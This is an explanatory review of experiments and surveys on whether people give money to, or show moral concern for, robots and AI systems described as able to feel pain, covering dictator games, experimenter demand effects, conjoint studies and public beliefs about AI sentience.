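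Dev tested a theory called Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines with social cues such as a face or a voice. On a strong reading of the theory, giving should fall gradually as recipients become less social, from humans to robots to computers to rocks. Dev found that giving dropped sharply between humans and everything else, with no such gradient among the non-human recipients. With real money, transfers to robots were indistinguishable from transfers to rocks. The results with imaginary money were still compatible with a weaker version of the theory.

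The abstract contains no averages, sample sizes or margins of error, so "indistinguishable" could mean that robots and rocks received almost identical amounts, or that the studies could not have detected a difference of several percentage points.

The finding is in tension with the 2026 paper's conclusion that giving to robots is "a robust and predictable phenomenon". Both could be true if people reliably give robots some money but give a rock just as much. It is harder to reconcile the thesis with the paper's finding that students gave more to some robots than to others even when the money was real. If a robot's appearance and apparent abilities affect giving that much, it is unclear why a robot would receive no more than a rock.

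The explanation may be what participants had to compare. A student who sees eighteen robots in a row, and rates each one just before deciding, has good reason to notice how they differ. If the same student also thinks about giving to a human, those differences may look trivial, and the student may group robots with rocks as things that do not need money. Dev and colleagues suggest that people might behave differently if the recipients were more varied. Likeability could also affect giving without any social regard for robots, since people might rather give money to a pretty rock than to an ugly one.

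In an older paper, *The Sharing Game*, Kennelly and Fantino (2007) had students choose twenty times between two splits of points, such as 7 for themselves and 9 for another player, or 5 for themselves and 3 for the other player. It made no difference whether the other player was supposedly a student or a computer. Real money did affect their choices, as students paid 7 cents a point chose the option with more for themselves 59% of the time, compared with 39% for students who were not paid.

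The most common strategy was to mix the two options so that both players ended up about equal, although someone who does not care what a computer earns should always take the 7 points. Mixing meant giving up points to reduce the other player's total, which is not generous, but it suggests that some people follow a rule of equal treatment without asking whether it makes sense for the recipient. Such a rule could also explain why anyone would share money with a rock.

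### Zero or half

In the thesis, transfers to non-human recipients clustered at two points, zero and an equal split. An average transfer of 25% to robots could mean that everyone gives a quarter of the sum, or that half of the participants give half and the rest give nothing. It would be natural to say that people have some concern for robots, but less than for humans, only if everyone gave a quarter. The second case looks more like a disagreement about whether robots are the kind of thing one shares with.

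Dev therefore argues that transfers to machines show whether people think the norm of sharing applies, and that researchers should not read them as measures of how much people care. The results of the two-step game fit this view well, because people gave in 39% of decisions and the average gift was close to half. The students' tendency to treat all eighteen robots alike also fits it well.

But clusters at zero and half do not show that the underlying concern is all or nothing. A standard economic model of fairness illustrates the problem. It assumes that people care about their own money but also dislike inequality, so that a person's satisfaction with a split is

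own money − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead).

Here α is how much the person minds having less than the recipient, and β is how much they mind having more. Each dollar Anna gives from her $10 leaves her with a dollar less and the recipient with a dollar more, so her lead shrinks by two dollars. Her satisfaction falls by 1 from the lost dollar and rises by 2β from the smaller lead. She gives nothing if β is below 0.5. If β is above 0.5, she gives until the split is equal, because giving more would leave her with less than the recipient.

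A small difference in concern can therefore change a transfer a lot, while a large difference may not change it at all. Suppose Anna's β is 0.7 for a human, 0.4 for a robot and 0.05 for a rock. She gives $5 to the human and nothing to the robot or the rock, although she minds being ahead of the robot eight times as much as being ahead of the rock. If a description of pain raised her β for the robot from 0.4 to 0.48, she would still give nothing, but a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 would take her from giving nothing to giving half.

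Concern too weak to make people give might show up when helping costs less. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, participants chose among splits in which giving up a little money could bring the partner a lot. They still put almost no weight on the machine's earnings when no person received them. This supports Dev's conclusion that ordinary machines get no special regard, and it makes a large hidden concern for them unlikely. It doesn't settle how people would treat a machine they believed could suffer.

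On Dev's account, describing an AI as having feelings should raise transfers in the pain and emotion experiments mostly because more people give, not because each gift is larger. Average transfers can't separate these two effects, but reporting the share of givers separately from the size of their gifts would be an easy way to check.

People may also accept the norm of sharing with robots for others but not for themselves when their own money is at stake. In Potinteu and colleagues' studies, where participants judged other people's gifts to robots, only about 24% of responses favored not sharing. In the two-step game, where students gave their own money, they refused in 61% of decisions. The questions and participants were too different for a precise comparison, but the contrast fits that possibility.

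### Dividing losses

Dev also had participants divide losses instead of gains. In a typical game of this kind, Anna and the recipient each start with $10, and Anna decides how to divide a $10 loss between them. If she takes $2 of the loss, the recipient loses $8. The final amounts could be the same as in a game about gains, but taking money away may feel more like causing harm than failing to give it does. So a person who would not give a robot money might still be reluctant to take money from it.

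The framing changed how people allocated money in Dev's studies for every type of recipient, including objects. Dev tested loss aversion and inequity aversion as explanations. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind losing a sum more than one enjoys gaining it, and if people apply it only to their own money, it should make them keep their own losses small. Inequity aversion is the dislike of unequal outcomes in the model above. The modeling favored inequity aversion, especially β, the discomfort of coming off better than the recipient. This implies that people were more generous with losses than with gains, because a person who dislikes having lost less than the recipient will take on more of the loss.

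Participants were more generous with losses toward humans, robots and objects alike. Objects cannot be hurt, so this generosity is not by itself a sign that participants did not want to hurt robots. To draw that conclusion, a researcher has to show that people would not also spare an object from losses.

In the pooled analysis, Dev separated the decision to share from the decision about how much to share. Whether people shared depended on the recipient, which Dev considers consistent with a wish to avoid harm. Among people who shared, the amount followed the same pattern for all recipients and was consistent with inequity aversion. A description of pain would therefore be most likely to affect whether people share, because it gives them a reason to think the recipient can be harmed.

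Even when the recipient is human, researchers disagree about whether losses make people more generous or more selfish. *Mind the framing when studying social preferences in the domain of losses* (2022) notes this disagreement and suggests that it may come from differences in how experimenters present the losses. Dev's result for robots might also change if the losses were presented differently.

### Equal treatment during the pandemic

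One study did find people who gave about as much to machines as to humans. In *Heuristic thinking and altruism toward machines in people impacted by COVID-19*, de Melo, Gratch and Krueger (2021) had 186 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk play twelve dictator games, six with supposed human recipients and six with computers. In each game they divided 12 tickets for a $30 lottery. The article doesn't mention any claim that the computers could feel anything.

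The participants also answered six questions, adapted from a screening test for post-traumatic stress disorder, about how the pandemic had affected them in the past month. People who reported a greater impact gave more to all recipients, but the increase was steeper for computers. The table shows the average transfers that the team's regression equations predict.

| Reported impact of the pandemic | To humans | To computers | Difference (percentage points) |
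|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 28% | 19% | 10 |
| Average | 44% | 38% | 6 |
| One standard deviation above average | 59% | 57% | 2 |

De Melo and colleagues attribute this to heuristic thinking, or relying on quick, intuitive answers instead of reflection. They argue that people under stress are less able to reflect, so they fall back on the habits they use with other people, which include sharing. They measured heuristic thinking with puzzles such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Participants who reported a greater impact gave more of the intuitive wrong answers.

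The team then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relation between two things passes through a third. The paths through heuristic thinking (24% of the effect) and faith in technology (16%) were significant. The team concluded that these two fully explained the effect, although together they account for only about 40% of it. The largest path, also about 40%, ran through participants' views on loyalty, authority and sanctity, but its estimate was less precise and not significant (p = 0.077). The team did not experimentally vary how much participants suffered from the pandemic, so even the significant paths are correlations.

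Careless answers are a serious alternative explanation. Two thirds of the participants screened positive, but so would someone who chose the middle option for all six questions about the pandemic, since they would score 18 and the cutoff was 14. Someone who picked the number of tickets at random would give about half on average, whether the recipient was a human or a computer. The most affected participants gave slightly more than half to both. They also gave more puzzle answers that were neither correct nor intuitive, which the team took as a possible sign of distraction.

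De Melo and colleagues say that their analysis excludes distraction because the path through it was not significant (p = 0.485). This is weak evidence, because counting odd answers to three puzzles is a crude way to measure attention. Participants as a whole changed their transfers when the recipients switched from humans to computers or the reverse after the sixth game, which supports the team's account because it shows that many were paying attention. But those may have been mostly the less affected participants.

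If the heuristic account is right, it can be reconciled with Dev's thesis. Dev rejects the idea that people automatically treat machines as social partners when giving has a real cost, but accepts that they may do so when little is at stake. If de Melo and colleagues gave out a single $30 prize, the average participant's chance of winning it was worth about 16 cents. When keeping all the lottery tickets is worth so little, people have little reason to consider whether a computer needs any.

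The study also included a measure closer to moral concern, which asked participants how much weight they gave to harm and fairness in moral judgments. The team included it because they thought the pandemic might have made people more empathetic, even toward machines. Participants more affected by the pandemic scored higher on these questions, but the estimated effect of those scores on equal treatment of machines was close to zero (p = 0.378). The people who gave machines as much as they gave humans do not appear to have done so because they cared more about harm.

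## Whether giving to a described bot is altruism

People can give money to a machine without caring what happens to it. To get from the result of Oudah and colleagues' pain experiment to a conclusion about concern takes three premises:

1. Givers believed that the robot could feel pain.
2. The description changed how much feeling they saw in the robot, and changed nothing else that affects giving.
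3. They gave the extra money for the robot's good.

If all three premises are true, the people who sent more money cared about a machine they thought could suffer. If any is false, something else explains at least part of the rise in transfers. A premise can also be true of some givers and false of others, so most of the evidence bears on how much of the extra money each explanation could account for.

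### Belief and supposition

People can treat a statement as true for a limited purpose without believing it. Readers of a novel work out what the heroine must be feeling, and may cry over her, while knowing she doesn't exist. Participants who read that a robot could feel pain may likewise have taken the sentence as one of the rules of a game and played accordingly. Most people think machines feel nothing, so this is at least as plausible as a single sentence changing their minds. In Lee and colleagues' emotion experiment, participants who had read that a machine felt emotions still tended to deny that it did.

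A study of avatars suggests that believing a recipient is real may matter less to giving than one would expect. In *Who tugs at our heart strings?*, Buchanan, Rolison and colleagues (2021) had 177 Americans divide an imaginary $10 with a series of other players, each represented by a photograph the player had supposedly chosen. The other players did not exist. Afterward, 47% of participants said they had believed the players were real, 45% said they had not, and 9% were unsure. The strength of this belief did not significantly correlate with how much people gave to any type of picture.

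Participants gave $4.59 on average when the other player's picture showed a baby with a visible abnormality, such as a cleft palate, and $3.37 when it showed an ordinary adult. Yet even the believers had no reason to think that a player with a picture of a baby was a baby. In their written explanations, 44% of participants mentioned how much the other player seemed to need the money, and only 2% said they had given less because a player seemed to have picked a photograph to manipulate them. Most people apparently responded to what the picture represented, much as readers respond to a fictional character.

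The study is limited evidence about belief. With 177 people, a correlation of up to about 0.15 could easily have gone unnoticed, and Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier dictator game in which people who doubted that the recipient was real gave less. The money was also imaginary, so playing along cost nothing. The pain experiment used real money, but participants earned only $3.41 each on average, so they could not have lost much by playing along. People spend more than that on novels they know are fiction, so giving real money does not show that participants believed the bot felt pain.

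To test the first premise, researchers could tell some participants that the robot can feel pain and ask others to imagine that it can. If both versions raised transfers equally, participants would not need to believe the robot can feel pain to give more. If only the assertion raised them, belief would probably matter. Researchers could also test for belief after the game, when people usually stop imagining what they were asked to imagine. They could tell participants that the laboratory plans to drop the robot down a flight of stairs, which should trouble anyone who really thinks it can suffer.

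If people give to a bot while only supposing that it can feel pain, this would still suggest they accept that a machine able to feel pain would deserve some help. That principle could become important if they came to believe that some machines do feel. But people can accept it without caring about any existing machine.

Some givers may have neither believed nor supposed anything about the robot's pain. They may have forgotten that the recipient was a machine and divided the money as they would with a person. Kennelly and Fantino's students, who treated a computer and a fellow student alike, may have done this. Oudah and colleagues checked that participants in the earlier study with six faces understood the games, but a person can fully understand the rules of a dictator game and still apply a habit formed with people. Nielsen and colleagues found that social variables predict who shares with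 a computer, which fits such a habit better than a misreading of the rules.

Confusion of this sort is a bigger problem for studies that compare transfers to robots with zero than for the pain experiment, which compares transfers to two robots. It should raise both transfers by the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged, unless the description of pain led more people to slip into treating the robot as a person.

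### What else the description changes

Suppose Anna reads that a robot feels pain, pities it, and comes to like it. Her liking is then part of how perceived feeling led her to give, so it does not threaten the second premise. Suppose instead that the sentence makes her picture a more human-like machine, and that she gives more to anything that resembles a person. She would then have given just as much to a robot described as having warm skin and a pulse. In both cases, the description would raise both her questionnaire rating of the robot and the amount she gives, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by measuring likeability or human-likeness afterward.

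The description probably changed more than whether people thought the robot could feel. Lee and colleagues' description of feeling also raised ratings of agency, and a robot in pain may seem more likeable or better able to benefit from money.

Buchanan and colleagues' experiments with photographs help narrow down why people give, at least for pictures of people. In their second study, 100 participants gave almost the same amount of an imaginary £10 to good-looking adults (£3.49) as to average-looking ones (£3.56), although a separate group had rated the first set much more attractive. Cuteness does not seem to have been decisive either, since participants in the first study gave £3.76 to pictured baby animals and £4.59 to pictured people over 80. The team concluded that people give more to those who look vulnerable or in need.

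Vulnerability is hard to rule out as an alternative explanation in the pain experiment because anything that can feel pain can be hurt. But a thing can be vulnerable without feeling anything, as a robot with a cracked casing is. If people gave as much to a robot described as fragile as to one described as able to feel pain, perceived feeling would not explain the giving. Vulnerability may not explain it either, since older people in the photographs who had a visible impairment looked more vulnerable than other older people but received almost the same amount, £5.25 against £5.22.

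Taken literally, the second premise is almost certainly false, and better wording would not fix it. Someone who learns that a machine can feel pain can reasonably infer that it is more advanced, more expensive and more like an animal than other machines. An experimenter cannot change such an important belief without changing some related ones. Researchers can, however, rule out the related beliefs one at a time. The description of planning in the pain experiment already ruled out the belief that the robot is more advanced.

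### Giving when taking is allowed

The third premise is about motive, which is hard to infer from giving in a dictator game. Suppose Anna gives Ben $1 because she wants him to have it. If the experimenter also allows her to take a dollar from Ben, her gift is worth as much to him as before, so she should still give it. List (2007) tested this in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* with students at the University of Maryland. Every student received $5, and the givers received another $5 that they could share. Some givers could only give, while others could also take money from the recipient.

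| What givers could do | Number of givers | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, all money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding one option to take money from the recipient halved the share of students who gave, and a wider range of taking options nearly eliminated giving. In the last group, dictators and recipients had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Two thirds of those dictators neither gave nor took. They seem to have respected what the recipient had earned but felt little need to add to it.

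Bardsley had already found a similar effect in a game where people could give up to seven units or take up to two. Cappelen and colleagues later found that the share of givers fell from 74% to 34%. In the most recent replication, *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026), the share fell less, from 64% to 42% among students in Brno, and the evidence was less decisive (p = 0.057).

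List suggests that people infer which social norm applies from the choices available. In the ordinary game, an authority figure hands people money and asks whether they would like to share it, and giving nothing is the most selfish option. When people can also take money from the recipient, giving nothing becomes a respectable middle option. Abraham and Krčál's data support this account. They asked givers what they thought the recipient expected, and the average answer went from receiving about €1 to losing about 70 cents when taking was allowed.

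In another version, they let the recipient decide whether to enter the game, which resembles asking for help. The option to take then reduced the share of givers only from 50% to 43%. With fewer than 40 givers in each group, this drop was not reliably smaller than the drop in the other version. If the result holds up, a robot that asks for something may be a better test of concern than one that only appears on a screen.

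Knowing they are in an experiment may affect how much people give even more than the choices on offer do. According to an abstract reproduced by Decision Science News, Winking and Mizer gave people some money and a chance to share it with a stranger, without telling them they were in a study, and nobody gave anything. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, a commentary on the study, gives the figure as zero out of 60 and warns against making too much of one study of one population.

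These results concern how much people give, while the pain experiment concerns a difference between two descriptions. Even if a norm explains why people send robots anything, concern for the robot could explain why they send more to the one in pain. But the wish to avoid looking selfish can also produce this difference, because keeping the whole sum seems more callous when the robot supposedly feels pain. People who want to think well of themselves therefore have more reason to give to that robot, even if they don't care what happens to it.

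Buchanan and colleagues found little sign of such a motive. They measured how much participants liked to present themselves favorably, using statements that are flattering but rarely true, such as a claim to always eat a healthy diet. Across two studies and seven types of picture, only one of 14 correlations between this measure and giving was significant. However, the scale measures how people present themselves to others, and people can also give to keep a good opinion of themselves.

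A better test would let givers also take from the robot, under both descriptions. People who gave to help the robot should still give, but those who gave to avoid looking callous could now do that for free by not taking. Among them, the difference between the two descriptions should appear in how many refrain from taking rather than in how many give.

### Hints about what the experimenter wants

When a sentence about pain comes just before a request for money, participants may also reason that the researchers mentioned pain because it was supposed to matter, and give more to be helpful. Randomly assigning the descriptions does not remove this demand effect, because the description itself causes it.

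De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, describe the problem with a simple model. In a dictator game, it amounts to assuming that a participant chooses the transfer that maximizes

satisfaction with the split + *φ* × *E* × transfer.

Here *φ* is how much the participant wants to please the experimenter, and *E* is what the participant thinks the experimenter wants, from −1 (certainly a small transfer) to +1 (certainly a large one). If either is zero, there is no demand effect. In an experiment with two descriptions, the measured gap equals the true effect plus the demand effect of the first description minus the demand effect of the second. The demand effects cancel out only if they are equal, and they probably differ between "capable of feeling pain" and "not capable of feeling pain".

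The team then deliberately created demand to see how far it could change how much people gave. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk divided $1 with another participant. Some were given a weak hint, in which they were told that the researchers expected people with these instructions to give more, or less, than they normally would. Others were given a strong hint, in which they were told that they would do the researchers "a favor" by giving more or less. The table shows the average transfers.

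| | Hint to give less | No hint | Hint to give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hint (758 people) | 31.8% | 31.3% | 38.2% |
| Strong hint (770 people) | 25.1% | 28.2% | 43.4% |

Both kinds of hint worked mainly in one direction. A weak hint to give more raised transfers by 7 percentage points, while a weak hint to give less had no detectable effect. This is a problem for the pain experiment, where any demand would push transfers upward. It is also slightly puzzling on List's account, because if the ordinary game already pressures people to give, a hint to give less should have relieved that pressure. Perhaps it did, but people already giving nothing could not give less.

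Suppose nobody cares about robots, but describing pain acts as a weak hint to give more and denying it acts as a weak hint to give less. The robot described as feeling pain would then receive about 6 percentage points more (38.2 − 31.8). With strong hints, the gap would be 18 points. De Quidt and colleagues argue that an explicit statement of what the researchers expect is more informative than the clues in a typical experiment, so 6 points is probably closer to an upper bound than to a best estimate.

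In Lee and colleagues' experiment, describing the simple machine as able to feel raised transfers by 20 points, three times as much as the weak hints did. However, the low end of the confidence interval is only 7 points. Experimenter demand also doesn't easily explain why the same description had no detectable effect when the machine could reason. In the pain experiment, demand could account for all of the description's effect if it raised transfers by 5 points, but would be a poor explanation if it raised them by 20.

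Later studies suggest that demand effects are often smaller still. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,254 people and includes a dictator game that replicated earlier work on demand. Information about the hypothesis changed what participants thought the researchers were testing (*E*) but didn't detectably change their behavior, so the model's *φ* seems to have been close to zero.

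Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use strong hints to reverse a known result. The hints mostly failed. For example, people usually overvalue small chances of winning, and undergraduates asked to aim low still offered an average of $1.74 for a one in ten chance of $10, which has an expected value of $1. Opposing hints did not eliminate any real effect the team tested, either in the laboratory or online.

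However, hints could create an effect where the true difference was zero. This happened in the larger online samples when people decided whether to take money sooner or later. That result is relevant to the pain experiment if, as a skeptic might think, people do not care at all whether a robot feels pain. The comparison is not exact, because Winichakul and colleagues used strong hints in opposite directions, and the pain experiment had only 150 people. A slight distortion is less likely to produce a significant result in a sample that small than in a large one.

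Researchers could protect Oudah and colleagues' design against this objection fairly easily by pairing the description of pain with a hint to give less, and the denial of pain with a hint to give more. Suppose that without hints, the robot described as feeling pain receives 30% and the other receives 20%. With hints, they receive 28% and 26%. If the added hints are stronger than any hint in the descriptions themselves, at least 2 points of the original gap do not come from demand. If the order reverses, demand could still explain the whole gap. De Quidt and colleagues found that repeating the task with a hint at the end of a session gives similar results to recruiting new people. In that version, about 65% of participants moved in the direction of a strong hint, 30% did not move, and 5% moved the other way.

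### A pattern that participants might guess

One defense of the pain experiment is that each description apparently raised transfers in only one game. Participants who just wanted to please the researchers would have sent more after either description in either game, so a general wish to please is unlikely to explain the results.

But the pattern is close to common sense, since people feel sorry for those who hurt and rely on those who can plan. A participant who wanted to help the researchers could have worked out which sentence was supposed to matter in which game. Seeing several versions of the description would have made this easier. Participants in Lee and colleagues' experiment saw only one, so their 20-point increase is harder to dismiss as the result of guessing the hypothesis.

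Participants may also be worse at guessing the hypothesis than this objection assumes. De Quidt and colleagues cite a study by Lambdin and Shaffer in which people were mostly poor at this across three tasks. Researchers could test this for the pain experiment by showing its materials to new people and asking what result the team hoped to find. If few can predict the pattern, demand cannot have produced it. If most can, demand remains possible, but a correct guess would not prove that anyone acted on it.

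### Norms as moral reasons

Even if givers followed a norm, they may have acted morally. List gives the example of helping an old lady cross the street. People help because the situation makes them responsible for her, and nobody thinks less of the help because a norm requires it. Much ordinary decency also comes from following norms, without any strong feeling for the person who benefits.

However, it matters a great deal which norm givers followed. The norm "share when someone hands you money and asks whether you want to share it" concerns the situation, so it applies even when the recipient is an object that can't feel anything. The taking experiments suggest that much of the giving in dictator games depends on a norm of this kind. The fall in transfers to robots when Dev and colleagues first asked students whether they wanted to give at all suggests the same. But anyone who gives to a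 robot because of the norm "help those who are suffering", which concerns the recipient, is treating the robot as something that can suffer.

The two descriptions in the pain experiment differed only in what they told participants about the recipient. So if a norm explains the gap in giving, it is more likely to be about suffering than about sharing. The third premise is stricter than it needs to be in this respect, because someone who gives out of a belief that one ought to help a creature in pain shows a kind of moral concern, even without any particular wish for this robot to be better off. Wanting to look good and wanting to please the experimenter remain rival explanations, since people with those motives would give just as much to a robot they considered worthless.

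### Altruism, sympathy, fairness and moral standing

Part of the difficulty is that "caring about a machine" can mean several things, and a dictator game does not measure them equally well.

Altruism is acting to benefit someone else even though it leaves you worse off. Anna is altruistic if she sends the robot $3 because she wants it repaired, and would ask for the $3 back if she learned that the money goes to the laboratory.

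Sympathy is a feeling that need not lead to action. For example, Anna winces when she reads that the robot can feel pain, but she keeps all $10 because her rent is due.

Fairness is about how one share compares with another. Anna, for example, sends $5 to every recipient, whether or not the recipient is in pain, because she thinks equal splits are right.

A being has moral standing if it can be wronged. Suppose Anna dislikes a robot and sends it nothing, but she thinks that a technician who hurt it for fun would wrong the robot itself, not only its owner.

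A transfer to a robot can reveal altruism, but it can also come from a sense of fairness that has nothing to do with the robot's feelings. People may also sympathize with a robot, or believe it has moral standing, and still give it nothing, so negative results are as limited as positive ones. In List's ordinary game, 29% of the students gave nothing to another student, and 90% gave nothing when they could take up to $5. This doesn't show that those students thought it acceptable to hurt the others, and a person who gives nothing to a robot may likewise still think it wrong to hurt one that can feel.

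## Other ways to measure concern for machines said to feel

Some researchers have studied concern for machines without asking people to give money. They have asked whether people would sacrifice a robot to save humans, which machines it would be worse to harm, and whether people would give up something to spare a machine from harm. In most studies that varied a machine's apparent feelings, people treated the machine better when it seemed able to feel. But in a game where people could earn a few cents by "harming" a chatbot, they declined about half the time, even though most did not believe it could suffer.

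### Sacrificing a robot to save people

In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), Nijssen, Paulus and colleagues asked people whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a robot with human-like features or a robot that was plainly a machine, according to *Robot saved, people take the hit*, a press release from Paulus's university, LMU Munich. Participants also read either a neutral story about the robot or one that gave it human attributes.

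*What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) reports that people were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but some refused to sacrifice a robot even to save people. Participants were more reluctant to sacrifice a robot when it looked human, and when it was presented as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions.

That story combined feeling with thinking, so the team separated them in a second study. One story showed a robot that acted on its own initiative, and another showed a robot with feelings. *Caring About Robots* (2019), which covers both studies, reports that the story about feelings had the larger effect. This agrees with the pain experiment, in which people gave more to a robot described as able to feel but not to one described as able to plan. The story about feelings is also a more natural test of the theory, because a robot that can feel has an obvious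 interest in avoiding harm.

*Caring About Robots* gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they could be small. Some people who refused to sacrifice the robot may just dislike causing harm by their own action, as people do in similar dilemmas with human victims. That can't explain why the story made a difference, since the action was the same in each version. But the dilemma was imaginary, so readers may have sympathized with the robot only as they would with a character in a novel.

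### Feeling compared with other traits

An experiment with two or three descriptions can show that feeling matters, but not how it compares with other traits a machine might have. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) compared eleven traits in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, using a conjoint experiment. In this method, most common in marketing, people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several ways, and researchers infer from the choices how much each difference matters.

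The team recruited 1,163 Americans through Prolific. Each read thirteen pairs of descriptions of "artificial beings" and chose which being would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of the eleven traits, and the team randomly varied how strongly each being had them. The table gives the effect of having a trait "to a great extent" rather than "not at all", with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

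| Trait | Increase in the chance that people chose the AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program | 9.1 |
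| Uses intelligence (compared with "somewhat") | 8.4 |

The eleventh trait was the AI's purpose, and people thought it worse to harm an AI built for companionship than one built for business, entertainment or experiments.

Participants had to choose one AI from each pair, so they chose the average AI exactly half the time. The published effects therefore imply that they chose an AI that expressed no emotions about 39% of the time and a very expressive one about 61% of the time. The rates varied less with how much an AI avoided damage, from 44% to 56%.

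The team deliberately left feeling itself out of the table and described only behavior, such as expressing emotions, because some people think that machines fundamentally cannot feel. People may have thought it worse to harm an expressive AI because they inferred that it had feelings, or because it seemed friendlier. An AI that tries to avoid damage hints that it can feel pain without seeming friendlier, and this trait had only about half the effect of expressing emotions. But the hint is weak, because a robot vacuum cleaner also avoids falling down the stairs. An AI determined to protect itself may also seem dangerous.

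In Gray and colleagues' original survey, morality and emotion recognition belonged to agency, but in Ladak and colleagues' study they affected moral consideration about as much as expressing emotions did. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and extend moral consideration to it only if it seems to mean well. A more ordinary explanation may be that many people would also think it worse to harm a kind person than a cruel one.

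Describing an AI as able to feel has a stronger effect on moral concern when the comparison is with other kinds of agency, such as autonomy. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy had the larger effect on how threatening the AI seemed. Describing the AI as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, much as Lee and colleagues' description of feeling had raised ratings of agency.

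These results are compatible because autonomy was also one of the weaker traits in the conjoint experiment. Studies will probably find that feeling matters more than initiative or autonomy, but they may not find that it matters more than moral judgment. This could also explain why Lee and colleagues found that reasoning raised ratings of moral standing as much as feeling did, since their reasoning machine understood people's emotions.

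Another limit of the conjoint experiment is that participants had to choose one of each pair, even if they thought nobody could ever wrong a machine. The choices therefore show how people rank the machines, but not whether they think any of them matter.

### Including a machine in a ball game

Psychologists study exclusion with Cyberball, an online game in which a few players throw a ball to each other. In the 2024 study *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk had 244 people play with another human and an AI virtual agent. The other human left the agent out in some participants' games and treated it fairly in the rest.

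Quantum Zeitgeist's *Humans Show Sympathy to AI Bots Excluded from Playtime Games* reports that most participants who saw the agent excluded threw the ball to it more often to make up for the unfairness. Older participants were more likely to see the exclusion as unfair.

The experiment varied how another player treated the agent, not whether the agent could feel, so it can't show that perceived feeling matters. It does suggest that people apply a rule of fair play to a machine without being told it has feelings. That rule may have little to do with the machine. A useful comparison would replace the agent with something nobody could feel sorry for, such as a wall that returns the ball. Participants also gave up nothing by throwing the ball to the agent.

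### What people believe about existing AI

In most of these experiments, researchers chose what participants read or saw about the machine's traits. Real chatbots come without such descriptions, so how people treat them depends more on what they already believe.

The main source on those beliefs in the United States is the AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) by the Sentience Institute, a research organization. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults said that sentient AI already exists, 45% said it does not, and 38% were unsure. The share who believed it exists was similar in 2023, at one in five.

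People seem more skeptical when asked for a probability. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median member of the public put the chance that at least one AI system already had subjective experience at 5%, and the median researcher put it at 1%. A minority gave high estimates, which raised the averages to 16% and 12%. The public's median estimate rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100.

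These beliefs may be hard to change with a description. In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola describes a study about Emma, an imaginary AI in the year 2100 that looks and behaves like a human. Caviola's team told some participants to assume that all experts agree Emma definitely has real feelings. These participants rated Emma's feelings higher than those who weren't told this, but still well below an ant's. Other versions added a year of daily contact and an emotional bond, then made Emma an exact digital copy of a human brain, and then gave her a lifelike body. Her average rating reached the ant's only once she had the body.

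People's ratings of Emma varied widely, and a study about an imaginary future is a poor guide to how people would treat an AI they had known for a year. But if unanimous expert opinion persuades people so little, one sentence about a robot's pain probably did not persuade most participants in the pain experiment.

### Whether sentient AI would deserve protection

More people accept that a sentient AI would matter than believe that one exists. The Sentience Institute reports that 75% of respondents to the 2021 AIMS survey agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48% agreed that they belong in the moral circle. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI in 2023. Support seems lower when the commitment is greater. The survey counts "somewhat agree" as agreement and leaves out people with no opinion,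 so these figures probably overstate how many people hold a firm view.

Dreksler and colleagues asked what should happen if people were confident that an AI had subjective experience. More respondents agreed than disagreed that it should have some moral protections, such as legal ones. But both the public and the researchers surveyed were divided on whether anyone should protect its welfare for its own sake. Support was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

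In the 2024 AIMS survey, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Supporters may have been concerned that such AI would suffer, but fear of it is at least as likely a reason. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it any moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, but its median estimate of the chance that such an AI existed was 5%. By their own standards, most people have no reason to give moral consideration to current chatbots.

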